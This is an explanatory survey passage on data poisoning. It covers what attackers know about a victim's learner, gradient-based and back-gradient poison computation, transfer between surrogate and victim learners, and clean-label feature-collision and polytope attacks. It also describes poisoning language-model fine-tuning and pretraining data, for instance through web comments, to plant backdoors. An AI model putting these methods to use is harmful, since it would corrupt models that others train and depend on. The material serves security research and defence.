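# What a data poisoning attacker can assume about the victim's learning algorithm

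## What the attacker may know when someone else trains the classifier

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker adds or changes examples in a machine-learning model's training set so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. The victim is the party that trains on the altered data, or the model that results. Most research concerns classifiers, which give each input one of a fixed set of labels, such as spam or not spam.

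NIST (2025), the US standards agency, divides poisoning attacks by what the attacker wants. An availability attack lowers accuracy on all inputs until the model is useless. A targeted attack changes the predictions only on a few chosen inputs, for example so that a particular malicious file passes as harmless. In a backdoor attack, the model learns to react to a pattern called the trigger. For example, it might give a photograph the attacker's label when there is a small patch in one corner, but classify it correctly without the patch. NIST dates the first known poisoning attack, on software that generated signatures of computer worms, to 2006. The survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) includes Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that picked up offensive statements while learning from its users, among the cases outside the laboratory.

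In the usual setting, the attacker controls only some of the data, while the victim picks the model, sets up the training and runs it. The attacker has to choose the poison before training, but whether it works depends on the victim's learning algorithm, which here means everything that turns a dataset into a classifier.

### One poison under several learning rules

In a simple case, the training examples are numbers on a line, with class A at 0, 1 and 2 and class B at 8, 9 and 10. The attacker wants the classifier to label 2.5 as B, though it clearly belongs with A, and adds one training example, 2.5 labelled B.

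Suppose the victim uses one-nearest-neighbour, which gives a new input the label of the closest training example. Before the attack, the closest example to 2.5 is 2, so its label is A. Afterwards, the closest example is the poison, at distance zero, so the label is B.

Suppose the victim uses nearest-centroid instead. This rule averages the examples of each class and gives a new input the label of the nearer average. Without poison, the averages are 1 for A and 9 for B, and the boundary is halfway between them, at 5. The poison lowers B's average to (8 + 9 + 10 + 2.5) / 4 = 7.375, which moves the boundary to about 4.19. The attack fails because the target, at 2.5, is still well within the region labeled A.

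An attacker who knew that the victim used centroids would instead have added a single, rather odd-looking example labelled B at −12. This lowers B's average to 3.75 and the boundary to about 2.38, so the target is classified as B. The same example has no effect against one-nearest-neighbour, because 2 is still the closest point to the target. The number of neighbours can matter too. If the victim lets the three nearest neighbours vote, the lone copy of 2.5 is outvoted two to one.

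| Poison (all labelled B) | One nearest neighbour | Three nearest neighbours | Nearest centroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A | A | A |
| One example at 2.5 | **B** | A | A |
| Two examples at 2.5 | **B** | **B** | A |
| One example at −12 | A | A | **B** |
| Two at 2.5 and one at −12 | **B** | **B** | **B** |

The last row is for an attacker who knows that the victim will use one of these rules, but not which one. Three examples cover all of the rules, which is one or two more than an attacker who knew the rule would need, but still manageable in a case this small.

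A surrogate is the model or learner that the attacker uses in place of the victim's to compute the poison. A poison transfers if it succeeds against a different learner from the one it was computed on. In the example, the single copy of 2.5, computed with one-nearest-neighbour as the surrogate, does not transfer to nearest-centroid.

### The parts of a learning algorithm, and who can learn them

Practical learning algorithms differ in many more ways than these. The victim chooses a model family, such as decision trees or neural networks, and for a neural network an architecture, meaning the kind, number and arrangement of its layers. A loss function scores the model's errors during training, and an optimiser uses those scores to adjust the weights (the numbers the model learns), with settings such as the size of each step and the number of passes over the data. With images, the victim may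 also augment the data by randomly cropping or flipping pictures. The weights start either at random values or at those of an earlier model. Training also involves other random choices, such as the order of the examples. For few-shot classifiers, the learning algorithm also includes a model trained on many earlier tasks.

An attacker can know some parts of the victim's training setup and not others. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) considers an attacker who knows the set of classifiers that training will choose from, but not the loss, the training procedure or the weights. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) assumes the attacker knows the data, the architecture, the settings and every weight at every step of training. What an outsider can find out in practice depends mostly on who does the training and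 when.

Some developers publish the whole recipe. Ai2's *OLMo 2*, a family of language models, comes with its training data, training code, reproducible recipes and intermediate checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). Ai2 (2025) describes this openness as the principle behind all its releases that year. An outsider can learn nearly every part on the list from such a release. However, the recipe describes a finished run, and the poison has to work on a later one. The attacker is betting that the developer, or someone who copies the developer, will reuse the recipe without much change. Even then, the random choices of the new run may well differ.

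A victim who fine-tunes downloads a model that someone else has trained and continues training it on their own data. If the weights are public and the attacker knows which model the victim used, the attacker can download the same file and learn the architecture and starting weights exactly. The victim still chooses the step size, the number of passes and whether to retrain all the layers or only the last one, so the attacker may not know these. Fine-tuning is common: *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 271 people who work with AI in industry, 48.1% of whom said they fine-tuned third-party models.

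In *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark for poisoning language models during fine-tuning, an attacker of this kind slips poisoned examples into a public dataset of instructions and answers. They make up about 1% of the dataset, or ten examples in one typical configuration. The attacker cannot alter the base model's weights, the training algorithm or the order of the data. These are limits on control rather than knowledge, since an attacker can know exactly which optimiser a victim uses and still be unable to change it. Threat models, the descriptions of what an attacker wants, knows and can change, sometimes combine the two. *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026), for instance, denies its attacker any "access to or control over" the training procedure, architecture and optimiser.

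With a managed service, a cloud provider trains or hosts the model, and customers send inputs and receive predictions. NIST notes that such services give out predictions without information about how the model was trained. Queries can make up for some of that missing information when an attacker wants to fool a finished model, but they help a poisoner less, because a model that answers queries has already been trained. The exception is a service that keeps learning. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of PDFRate, an online detector of malicious PDF files that let users dispute its classifications. If the operator retrains on that feedback, an attacker can probe the model, poison it and probe it again. Cinà and colleagues also discuss the case in which the service itself is the attacker.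 A dishonest trainer knows the learning algorithm because it chose it, and can tamper with far more than the data.

The attacker knows least when an unknown party will train the model later. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) described this situation in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*. Their poisons are clean-label, meaning that each keeps a label a human would call correct, so an attacker could leave them on the web and wait for a bot to collect them. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) made collection more reliable. One of its methods is to edit Wikipedia just before a scheduled snapshot, so that the altered text will enter datasets built from that snapshot. The attacker still doesn't know who will train on those datasets, or how. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational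 Propaganda*, study an attacker who plants text in the comment sections of web pages, hoping to reach future language models. This attacker has no access to the training code, the data or the weights, but can test a text beforehand on the filtering software that some developers publish.

The clearest case of such an attacker's assumptions failing comes from facial recognition, where the attackers are people trying to protect their privacy. Fawkes and LowKey subtly alter people's photographs before they post them, so that a recognition system trained on the pictures will fail to identify them later. Both tools compute the alterations on surrogate models, since users cannot know which system a company will build. In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) tested the tools on pictures of celebrities, against models older and newer than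 the tools themselves. Fawkes, released in July 2020, was ineffective against MagFace, a model from March 2021. LowKey failed against a recogniser that the researchers built by fine-tuning CLIP, an image model that OpenAI had released in the same month as LowKey. The trainer's final step in these experiments was always the one-nearest-neighbour rule of the toy example, but the network that turned each photograph into the numbers to be compared changed. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues attribute the failure to the order of moves. The user commits to an alteration once, and the trainer, who acts second, can wait years for a method that defeats it.

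### Levels of knowledge

Muñoz-González and colleagues set out a notation for what an attacker knows, θ = (D, X, M, w), that later work still uses. D is the training data, X is the set of features (the measurements by which the learner represents each example), M is the learning algorithm together with the objective it minimises, and w is the trained parameters. An attacker with perfect knowledge knows all four. An attacker with limited knowledge is missing some and uses estimates instead, which the notation marks with a hat.

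In the surrogate-data case of limited knowledge, written (D̂, X, M, ŵ), the attacker knows the features and the algorithm but not the training data, and collects similar data from elsewhere. In the surrogate-learner case, written (D, X, M̂, ŵ), the attacker knows the features and the training data, perhaps because the data is public, but not the algorithm, and trains a substitute on the data. This case also covers an attacker who knows the victim's algorithm but cannot work out a good attack on it, and so computes the poison using a more tractable algorithm.

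The scheme's treatment of the trained parameters w is slightly awkward for poisoning, because training on poisoned data produces new ones. An attacker who has the data, the features and the complete algorithm can compute the parameters, apart from the effect of random choices, so knowing w adds little. The starting weights matter much more, but the notation has no separate symbol for them.

Many papers use a simpler pair of terms: in a white-box attack the attacker knows the victim's model or learner, and in a black-box attack the attacker does not. Papers draw the line between the two differently. Cinà and colleagues count an attacker with partial knowledge who works through surrogates as black-box. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) gives its attacker the data, the features, the model and the objective, but still calls the knowledge limited because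 the attacker does not know which defence the victim uses. There are also finer scales, such as the FAIL model, which according to *WAPP* (2026) grades features, algorithm, instances and leverage. Because the labels vary, a reader has to check which parts of the victim's training the attacker did not know.

### Should one assume that the attacker knows everything?

The classic argument for assuming that the attacker knows the learning algorithm comes from Kerckhoffs's principle in cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) applies this principle to a detector that flags network traffic lying too far from the average of past traffic. Kloft and Laskov write that one must assume the attacker knows which algorithm the defender runs and how it operates. They concede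 that the training data or the finished model may be harder to get, but they think it is fairly easy in their own case, because an attacker who listens in on the same application sees roughly the same harmless traffic that the detector learned from.

The analogy with ciphers holds only up to a point. A cipher can be public because its key stays secret, but a learning algorithm has no obvious equivalent of the key. Private training data or the random choices made during training might serve, but nobody designed either to withstand an attacker. This accidental secrecy may fail without anyone noticing, which could be a reason to assume that the attacker knows even more. However, it is not evidence that attackers usually have that knowledge.

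Grosse and colleagues conclude that research is "often too generous with the attacker". Only 6.6% of their respondents said that their training data was publicly accessible, and 75.5% said that outsiders had no access to the model. Grosse and colleagues compared these answers with 16 poisoning papers, of which 13 let the attacker alter between 10% and 30% of the training data and the other three allowed more. Cinà and colleagues similarly criticize attacks that assume control of almost the entire training set. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (2022) puts impractical threat models first among the field's open problems.

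The survey does not establish how much an attacker could know. Of the respondents who kept their training data closed, about four in ten drew at least some of it from public sources, where an attacker could have reached it earlier. The questions about access covered data, models and outputs, so the answers show little about how often an outsider could guess the architecture or the loss. Guessing these may not be difficult for a standard task.

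Much of the disagreement comes from using one kind of experiment for two purposes. Someone who wants to test a defence has good reason to assume an attacker with full knowledge. *TraceGuard* (2026), which proposes a filter for poisoned training data, assumes the attacker knows the victim's exact architecture, training objective and data sources, and everything about the filter. Even if the filter fails only against such an attacker, its designers have learned where it is weak. The assumption is even more useful for a formal guarantee. If *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* certifies a model against an attacker who knows everything, the certificate also covers attackers who know less, provided they make only the permitted changes and don't reorder the training examples.

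Surviving an actual white-box attack is weaker evidence of robustness than a certificate. Muñoz-González and colleagues say that perfect knowledge shows the upper bound on the damage, but strictly, only the best possible attack reaches that bound. Cinà and colleagues consider the optimisation for such an attack too computationally demanding to carry out in full on modern deep networks. Researchers run approximations instead, and a defence that withstands one may fail against another.

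Forecasting what real attackers will achieve requires a probability for every assumption. Graf and colleagues estimate these probabilities for the early stages of their comment attack. They found comments on 3.4% of the web pages in their sample. Of the comments they planted in simulation, 71.9% survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of those then got through the filters. Multiplying these rates gives each page an attacker tries about a 0.13% chance of adding a poisoned document to the training set. Earlier work suggests that 250 poisoned documents are enough for a backdoor, so an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages, which could be done with automated commenting.

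If a poison is computed on one particular learner, the forecast must also be multiplied by the chance that the poison works on whatever learner the victim uses. White-box experiments in effect set that chance to one. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) explicitly uses the white-box setting to measure the strongest threat a defender could face, and notes that attacks computed on surrogates suffer a "severe performance drop".

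## Attacks computed for one learning algorithm and tested on another

How much less effective a poison is against an unfamiliar learning algorithm depends partly on how the attacker computed it. The most exacting method starts from a complete description of one learning algorithm and uses calculus to work out how each small change to a poison example would change the trained model. Researchers first developed this method for classifiers simple enough to solve exactly, then extended it to neural networks and began to test the poisons on other learning algorithms.

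### One example against a support vector machine

A support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes with a boundary that leaves a wide margin on either side. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, showed that one well-chosen training example can do a lot of damage to an SVM. They assume that the attacker knows the learning algorithm and the training data, though they concede that knowing the training data is generally unrealistic.

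The attacker copies an example of one class, gives it the other class's label, and then adjusts its features in small steps. Each step goes in the direction that most increases the SVM's loss on a validation set, a separate collection of clean examples. The attacker retrains the SVM after every step and stops when the loss barely rises.

Biggio and colleagues tried this on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. They trained each SVM on 100 images to tell two digits apart, such as 7 and 1. In the runs they show in detail, a single poison image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. The attack began with a mislabelled digit, and the error kept climbing as the image changed, so mislabelling explains only part of the increase. A 7 labelled as a 1, for example, ended up with a straighter lower stroke, more like a real 1. The results varied considerably between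 random samples of images, as one would expect with such small training sets.

### The gradient of a poison example

The attacker here faces a bilevel problem, an optimisation whose objective depends on the result of another optimisation. The outer problem is to choose the poison, and the inner problem is the victim's training.

Let x be the features of one poison example, whose label stays fixed, and let w be the model's weights. T(w, x) is the training loss on all the training data, including the poison. V(w) is the quantity the attacker wants to raise, such as the loss on clean validation examples. An attacker who wants particular mistakes can instead take V to be minus the loss on examples that carry the attacker's chosen labels. The problem is then:

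Choose x to maximise V(ŵ), where ŵ is the w that minimises T(w, x).

The poison does not appear in V directly. It affects V only by changing the trained weights ŵ, so by the chain rule

dV/dx = Jᵀg,

where g is the gradient of V with respect to the weights, and J = dŵ/dx describes how the trained weights would shift if the poison moved slightly. The hard part is J. The attacker could estimate it by nudging each feature and retraining, but an MNIST image has 784 pixels and the attacker needs a new estimate after every step.

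A property of finished training offers a shortcut. At a minimum of the training loss, its gradient with respect to the weights is zero. This is called stationarity. If the poison moves slightly and the victim retrains, the weights settle at a new minimum, where the gradient is zero again. The total change in the gradient must therefore be zero. Part of that change comes directly from the poison's movement, and the rest comes from the weights' response to it:

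C + JᵀH = 0.

Here C contains the mixed second derivatives of T, which describe how the training gradient changes with the poison's features. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of T with respect to the weights, which describes how the training loss curves around its minimum. If H has an inverse, then Jᵀ = −CH⁻¹, and

dV/dx = −CH⁻¹g.

The attacker moves x a small step along this gradient, retrains, and recomputes it. For some learners, such as SVMs that compare each new input with stored training examples, the poison can also appear directly in V, which adds another term to the gradient.

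We can apply the formula to the nearest-centroid rule from the number line example. Class B has examples at 8, 9 and 10 and a poison at x, and its average w minimises half the sum of squared distances to these four points. The derivative of that sum with respect to w is 4w − 27 − x, so H = 4 and C = −1. This gives J = 1/4, so moving the poison by 1 moves the average by 1/4. The attacker wants a lower average, so V = −w and g = −1. The gradient is therefore −1/4, and the attacker should move the poison left. Once it passes −11, B's average drops below 4, the boundary drops below 2.5, and the target changes class. The same procedure has no useful gradient against one-nearest-neighbour, because the target's label stays constant as the poison moves and then jumps when the poison becomes the closest example.

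The three factors in the gradient call for different knowledge:

| Factor | What it measures | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| g | Effect of the weights on the attacker's objective | Trained weights, and the attacker's own objective and validation data |
| H | Curvature of the training loss | Victim's loss, trained weights and all the training data |
| C | Effect of the poison on the training gradient | Victim's loss, trained weights and the poison itself |

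All three also depend on the architecture, which determines how the weights turn an input into a prediction. "Victim's loss" includes any regularisation, a penalty on large weights that keeps the model simple. The training loss is a sum over examples and only one term contains the poison, so the other training examples affect C only through the trained weights. H and the weights become estimates when the attacker uses surrogate data, and everything in the table becomes an estimate when the attacker uses a surrogate learner.

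If the training loss has a single minimum, the attacker can ignore the optimiser, the step size and the starting weights, because every training run that reaches the minimum produces the same model. Many simple learners have such a loss, but neural networks do not.

### Following the training run backwards

The formula is hard to apply to neural networks for two reasons. Developers usually stop training before the gradient reaches zero, so the stationarity condition holds only approximately. The Hessian is also very large. Even a network with 450,000 weights, small by modern standards, has a Hessian with about 200 billion entries. Muñoz-González and colleagues note that an attacker can avoid writing out the matrix by solving the linear system Hv = g iteratively, using only products of H with a vector. But the attacker must still train the model to high accuracy each time they change the poison.

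Their alternative, back-gradient optimisation, replaces the exact minimum with a fixed number of training steps. In gradient descent, each step subtracts a multiple of the training gradient from the weights. The poison contributes to that gradient, so it influences the weights at every step, and each influence carries forward into later steps. The attacker works backwards from the final weights, tracking how a change to the weights at each step would have affected V, and uses this to add up the poison's influence over all the steps.

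Ordinary differentiation through training requires storing the weights from every step. Back-gradient optimisation instead reconstructs them by undoing the steps one at a time, which works for gradient descent with a fixed step size and for some common variants. The computing time grows in proportion to the number of steps, which can be modest. Muñoz-González and colleagues used 200 for a small neural network and 80 to 100 for linear models. MetaPoison, a later attack on larger networks, unrolls only a few steps.

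This method widens the range of learners that an attacker can target, but it also makes the poison depend on the starting weights, step size and length of the one training run that the attacker differentiates through. If the loss has many minima, a victim who starts from different weights may end up with different final weights and a different gradient.

### Known and surrogate learners

Muñoz-González and colleagues tested their attack on a collection of 4,601 emails, some of them spam, and on a mix of ransomware and harmless programs. The learners were logistic regression, Adaline, and a neural network with one hidden layer of ten neurons. The first two are linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold. The attacker inserted up to 20 poisons into each training set of 100 clean examples, aiming to raise the error on all inputs.

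When the attacker knew the learning algorithm, poisoning 15% of the spam data raised the error of the linear classifiers up to 30% and that of the neural network up to 25%. On the ransomware data, the neural network seemed just as vulnerable as the linear classifiers.

The researchers then computed the poison on one learner and trained another on it. The attacker still had the victim's exact training data, so any loss of effect came from the change of learner. Poisons computed on either linear classifier had a very similar effect on the other. They did less, but still noticeable, damage to the neural network. Poisons computed on the neural network did much less damage to the linear classifiers. Transfer between two learners can therefore depend on which one the attacker uses as the surrogate.

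The attack was weak against a larger network. Muñoz-González and colleagues trained a convolutional neural network, a type designed for images, with more than 450,000 weights to distinguish three MNIST digits. They added ten poisons to its 1,000 training images. Although they computed the poisons by differentiating through the network's own training, the error rose only slightly, and not significantly. In the same setting, the attack on logistic regression raised the error from 2% to 4.3%, compared with 2.1% for randomly mislabelled images.

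Neither set of poisons transferred. Those computed on logistic regression had no effect on the convolutional network, and those computed on the network affected logistic regression about as much as random mislabelling. The second result is weak evidence about transfer, because those poisons had barely worked on the network itself. They may have failed on logistic regression because the attack changed the digits too little for the difference to be visible, and such small changes hardly affect a linear classifier.

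This experiment used ten poisons and five random splits of the data, and it was a proof of concept, as Muñoz-González and colleagues 
present it. It still shows that knowing the learner does not guarantee being able to poison it. Two years later, researchers still described efficient attacks on the overall accuracy of neural networks as an open problem.

### Why some poisons transfer

In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2019) offer an explanation of transfer based on the same gradients. An attacker with a surrogate moves the poison in the direction that raises the surrogate's objective fastest. Whether this also raises the victim's objective depends on the angle between the surrogate's gradient and the victim's.

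Suppose the poison has two features and the surrogate's gradient is (3, 4), which has length 5. A step of length 0.1 in that direction changes the features by (0.06, 0.08). For such a short step, the rise in the victim's objective is approximately the dot product of the step and the victim's gradient. If the victim's gradient is also (3, 4), the rise is about 0.06 × 3 + 0.08 × 4 = 0.5.

| Victim's gradient | Alignment with (3, 4) | Rise in the victim's objective |
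|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 1 | 0.5 |
| (4, 3) | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| (4, −3) | 0 | 0 |
| (8, 6) | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Alignment, the cosine of the angle between the gradients, is the fraction of the best possible rise that the attacker achieves by following the surrogate. The attacker loses only 4% of the effect against a victim with gradient (4, 3), but all of it against one with gradient (4, −3). Alignment alone does not determine the damage. The victim's gradient in the last row is twice as long, so the step does almost twice as much damage as it would to a victim identical to the surrogate.

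The length of the victim's gradient depends partly on the model's complexity, which Demontis and colleagues vary through regularisation. Strongly regularised models are simpler and smoother, and their objectives tend to change less when a training example moves. Gradient lengths can be compared only between versions of the same learner, not between, say, an SVM and a neural network.

A surrogate can also mislead the attacker if its objective is unstable, meaning that training it on a fresh sample of similar data would move the objective's peaks. A poison placed at one of those peaks may be there only by chance. Demontis and colleagues measure this instability by the variance of the surrogate's loss across different training sets.

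### Poisoning experiments with many pairs of learners

Demontis and colleagues tested the account on poisoning with classifiers trained on 500 images to distinguish the digits 8 and 9. The attacker knew the victim's features but not its training data or type of classifier. The surrogates were linear SVMs, logistic regression, ridge classifiers (another linear method), and SVMs with an RBF kernel, which can draw curved boundaries. Each had a weakly and a strongly regularised version. The victims also included neural networks and random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees.

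Model complexity mattered even when the attacker knew everything. With poison making up 5% of the training data, a weakly regularised linear SVM had an error of 30%, compared with 6% for a strongly regularised one. For logistic regression, the errors were 24% and 9%.

The following table gives some of the error rates when poison made up 20% of the data. "Weak" and "strong" refer to regularisation. The researchers had no gradient-based attack that worked directly on the last three victims.

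| Victim | No poison | Known learner and data | Surrogate: linear SVM, weak | Surrogate: logistic regression, strong | Surrogate: RBF SVM, weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM, weak | 4% | 34% | 29% | 40% | 37% |
| Linear SVM, strong | 4% | 9% | 6% | 26% | 5% |
| Logistic regression, strong | 5% | 28% | 6% | 26% | 6% |
| RBF SVM, weak | 3% | 37% | 15% | 4% | 42% |
| Random forest, no depth limit | 5% | – | 5% | 5% | 5% |
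| Neural network, two hidden layers | 4% | – | 12% | 5% | 8% |
| Convolutional network | 4% | – | 11% | 3% | 7% |

In three of these cells, the surrogate is the same kind of learner as the victim, with the same regularisation, but is trained on different data. The errors are 29%, 26% and 42%, compared with 34%, 28% and 37% for an attacker who also has the victim's data. Not having the victim's data therefore made little difference in this experiment.

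When the attacker didn't know the victim's learning algorithm, the attack could lose almost none of its effect or almost all of it. Poison computed on the strongly regularised logistic surrogate raised the error of the weakly regularised linear SVM to 40%, but left that of the weakly regularised RBF SVM at 4%, barely above its normal rate. Poison from any of the surrogates hardly affected random forests. Demontis and colleagues suggest that forests and neural networks may have enough capacity to fit a few strange examples without changing how they classify the rest.

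Some surrogates produced more damaging attacks than the victim model itself, so the white-box result was not an upper bound on the damage. The likely reason is that gradient ascent can get stuck on a minor peak of a rugged objective, and a smoother surrogate can lead the attacker past it. For the strongly regularised linear SVM, the figure was 26% with the logistic surrogate and 9% with full knowledge.

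The best surrogates generally had about the same level of regularisation as the victim, although strongly regularised logistic and ridge surrogates worked well against linear victims, whether weakly or strongly regularised. Demontis and colleagues therefore advise a poisoner to find out how strongly the victim is regularised. On a second dataset, of face photographs, they found no significant difference between weakly and strongly regularised surrogates, perhaps because the training sets had only 300 images.

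Gradient alignment only loosely predicted how well poisons transferred. Its correlation with the ratio of the error from a surrogate attack to the error from a white-box attack was 0.31, which is statistically significant but leaves most of the variation unexplained. One reason may be that the theory describes a single short step, whereas these poisons moved a long way and up to 125 of them acted together. An attacker who does not know the victim also cannot measure the alignment, which limits its use in planning an attack.

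Test-time attacks, which alter an input to a trained model rather than the training data, gave different results. On the same two digits, alignment had a correlation of 0.91 with the corresponding ratio. Regularising the surrogate more strongly also had the opposite effect. For a moderate alteration of the test images, switching from a weakly to a strongly regularised linear SVM as surrogate raised the average error across the victims from 22% to 69%, whereas the same switch lowered the average error from poisoning from 11% to 6%. There is much more evidence that test-time attacks transfer, but these differences make it a poor guide to poisoning.

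### Taking away one kind of knowledge at a time

An attacker facing a real system may lack several things at once, and experiments that replace both the learner and the data cannot easily show which loss matters most. Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, separate them with a model named after its four dimensions:

- **Features:** which of the measurements used by the victim the attacker knows.
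- **Algorithm:** how much the attacker knows about the learner and its settings.
- **Instances:** which of the victim's training examples the attacker has.
- **Leverage:** which features the attacker can change, a matter of control rather than knowledge.

Suciu and colleagues varied these dimensions using their own attack, StingRay, which tries to get one chosen target misclassified. In their main security example, the attacker wants a detector to classify a malicious Android app as harmless. StingRay selects harmless apps that resemble the target and copies about ten of the target's features, such as permissions it requests, into each. The attacker does not control the labels, so the altered apps must still look harmless to whoever labels them. When the researchers built thousands of such apps and submitted them to VirusTotal, a service that runs many virus scanners, 89% of those made from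 apps it considered harmless still passed.

The attacker adds these apps to their own copy of the training data, retrains a surrogate and checks whether it misclassifies the target. If it doesn't, they add more, up to 425 apps, or 0.5% of the training set. They normally release the poison only if the surrogate misclassifies the target. The victim was a linear SVM with more than 545,000 features, and the researchers attacked 1,717 targets.

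The next table shows three success rates for each attacker. The first is the rate the attacker sees on the surrogate. The second counts successes on the victim when the attacker releases only the poisons that worked on the surrogate. The third counts successes on the victim when the attacker releases every poison.

| What the attacker lacked | On the surrogate | On the victim, selected poisons | On the victim, all poisons |
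|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Features: 80% unknown | 79% | 3% | 5% |
| Features: 40% unknown | 77% | 12% | 13% |
| Algorithm: used a different linear learner | 42% | 33% | 42% |
| Algorithm: did not know the SVM's settings | 38% | 35% | 48% |
| Instances: had only a tenth of them | 69% | 27% | 27% |
| Instances: had a similar set, half the size | 36% | 29% | 39% |
| Leverage: could change about 40% of features | 32% | 32% | 32% |

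Not knowing the algorithm lowered the attacker's success rate from 50% to 33–35%. Much of that loss came from the attacker withholding effective poisons because they failed on the surrogate. Releasing every poison would have given a success rate of 42–48%. Missing features lowered the success rate far more, to 12% or less, and the attacker could not tell, because the rate estimated on the surrogate was almost 80%.

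StingRay's design helps explain why the algorithm mattered so little. To attack the malware detector, the attacker chooses starting apps that are similar to the target and copies features from the target, and neither step uses a model. The attacker uses the surrogate mainly to decide whether to go ahead and when to stop. In a poison built from −CH⁻¹g, by contrast, every factor changes with the learner.

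Suciu and colleagues also attacked a convolutional network trained to classify the small colour photographs in CIFAR-10. Here StingRay does use the surrogate to make the poison, altering images until one of the surrogate's inner layers represents them much as it represents the target. With full knowledge, 70% of 100 attacks succeeded. The success rate was 65% when the surrogate had one layer fewer than the victim, and 67% when it had half as many neurons in some layers. Limits on the other three dimensions gave rates between 62% and 78%. With 100 targets per experiment, many of these differences could be due to chance.

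Even the attacker with full knowledge had a lower success rate on the victim's network (70%) than on their own copy (78%). Suciu and colleagues traced this gap to randomness in the order in which the software processed the training examples. In this experiment, that randomness lowered the attacker's success rate more than using the wrong architecture did.

But the image attack had a considerable advantage. The victim finished its ordinary training first, then updated its weights on small batches that contained the poison. The researchers tried batches of 32 images with 4, 16 or all 32 poisoned, and kept the proportion that worked best. A full training run from random weights, with a few poisoned images mixed into the data, would be a harder test.

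Leverage, the attacker's ability to influence features, could matter more than any kind of knowledge. Suciu and colleagues also attacked a random forest that predicts which organisations will suffer a data breach, giving the attacker full knowledge of the model. The attack succeeded 63% of the time in one scenario, but only 5% in another where the attacker could influence fewer features.

The comparison between the four dimensions is somewhat uneven, because hiding 80% of the features is a drastic loss, whereas the surrogates for an unknown algorithm were all similar to the victim's: another linear classifier, an SVM with different settings, or a slightly smaller version of the same network. An attacker who can guess the family of the victim's learner may do nearly as well as one who knows it exactly, but a guess outside the family can fail completely, as it did when Demontis and colleagues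 used logistic regression to poison an RBF SVM.

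## A benchmark that changed the victim's training one choice at a time

By 2020, several papers had introduced clean-label attacks on neural networks, but each tested its attack on its own choice of network, optimiser and dataset. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) repeated four of these experiments, then changed the victim's training to see which details the attacks depended on.

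### Attacks on the feature extractor

An image classifier usually consists of a feature extractor, which turns an image into a list of numbers called features, and a final linear layer, which scores each label using a weighted sum of those features. In transfer learning, the victim takes an extractor already trained on a large dataset and trains a new final layer on their own images. If the victim leaves the extractor unchanged, an attacker who has a copy of it can compute the features of any image before the victim starts training.

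Shafahi and colleagues used this in an attack called feature collision. The attacker picks a target image t and a base image b from the class whose label the target should get. The poison is the image x that minimises

‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²,

where f(x) stands for the features of x. The first term pulls the poison's features towards those of the target, the second keeps the poison looking like the base image, and β sets the balance. If the victim's final layer learns to label the poison "dog", it will probably also label a fish with almost the same features "dog". The attacker doesn't have to differentiate through the victim's training, but does need f.

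Shafahi and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the network and its weights but not the training data. They consider this reasonable because developers often reuse a few well-known networks as feature extractors. When the extractor was known and frozen and the task was to tell dogs from fish, a single poison image succeeded in all 1,099 tests. This setup helped the attacker because the final layer had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 training images, so it could fit every image, including the poison.

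The attack is harder if the victim retrains every layer, because the early layers then adjust until the poison's features are back among those of its own class, while the target's features stay where they were. Against such a victim, Shafahi and colleagues needed about 50 poisons to reach success rates of up to 60%, and they blended a faint copy of the target into each one.

Two images that collide in one extractor may be far apart in another. The convex polytope attack, from *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019), therefore tries to surround the target with poisons instead of placing one on top of it. The attacker chooses k poisons x₁, …, xₖ and weights c₁, …, cₖ to minimise

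‖f(t) − Σ cⱼ f(xⱼ)‖² / ‖f(t)‖².

The weights cannot be negative and must sum to 1, and no pixel may change by more than a limit ε. When the expression reaches zero, the target's features are a weighted average of the poisons' features. A linear layer's scores for the target are then the same weighted average of its scores for the poisons, so a layer that labels all the poisons "ship" must label the target "ship" too.

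Suppose an extractor produces two features and places three poisons at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 3), and a target at their average, (2, 1). If the final layer scores the poisons 1, 2 and 3, with positive scores meaning "ship", it scores the target 2. A target at (2, −1) lies outside the triangle, so it can score negative even when all three poisons score positive.

The guarantee holds only in the extractor that the attacker used. To make the attack more likely to work on an unknown extractor, the attacker can sum the same expression over several surrogate networks, with separate weights for each, and look for poisons that surround the target in all of them.

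*Bullseye Polytope* (Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues, 2020) points out a weakness in this method. Once the target is just inside the triangle, say at (2, 0.1), going further doesn't improve the optimisation's objective. If the victim's extractor places the target 0.2 lower relative to the poisons, the target is outside again. Bullseye polytope fixes every weight at 1/k, which puts the target at the centre, where a small shift is less likely to move it outside. Fixing the weights also cut the computing time for a set of five poisons from about 1,000 minutes to 47.

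### Changing the original experiments

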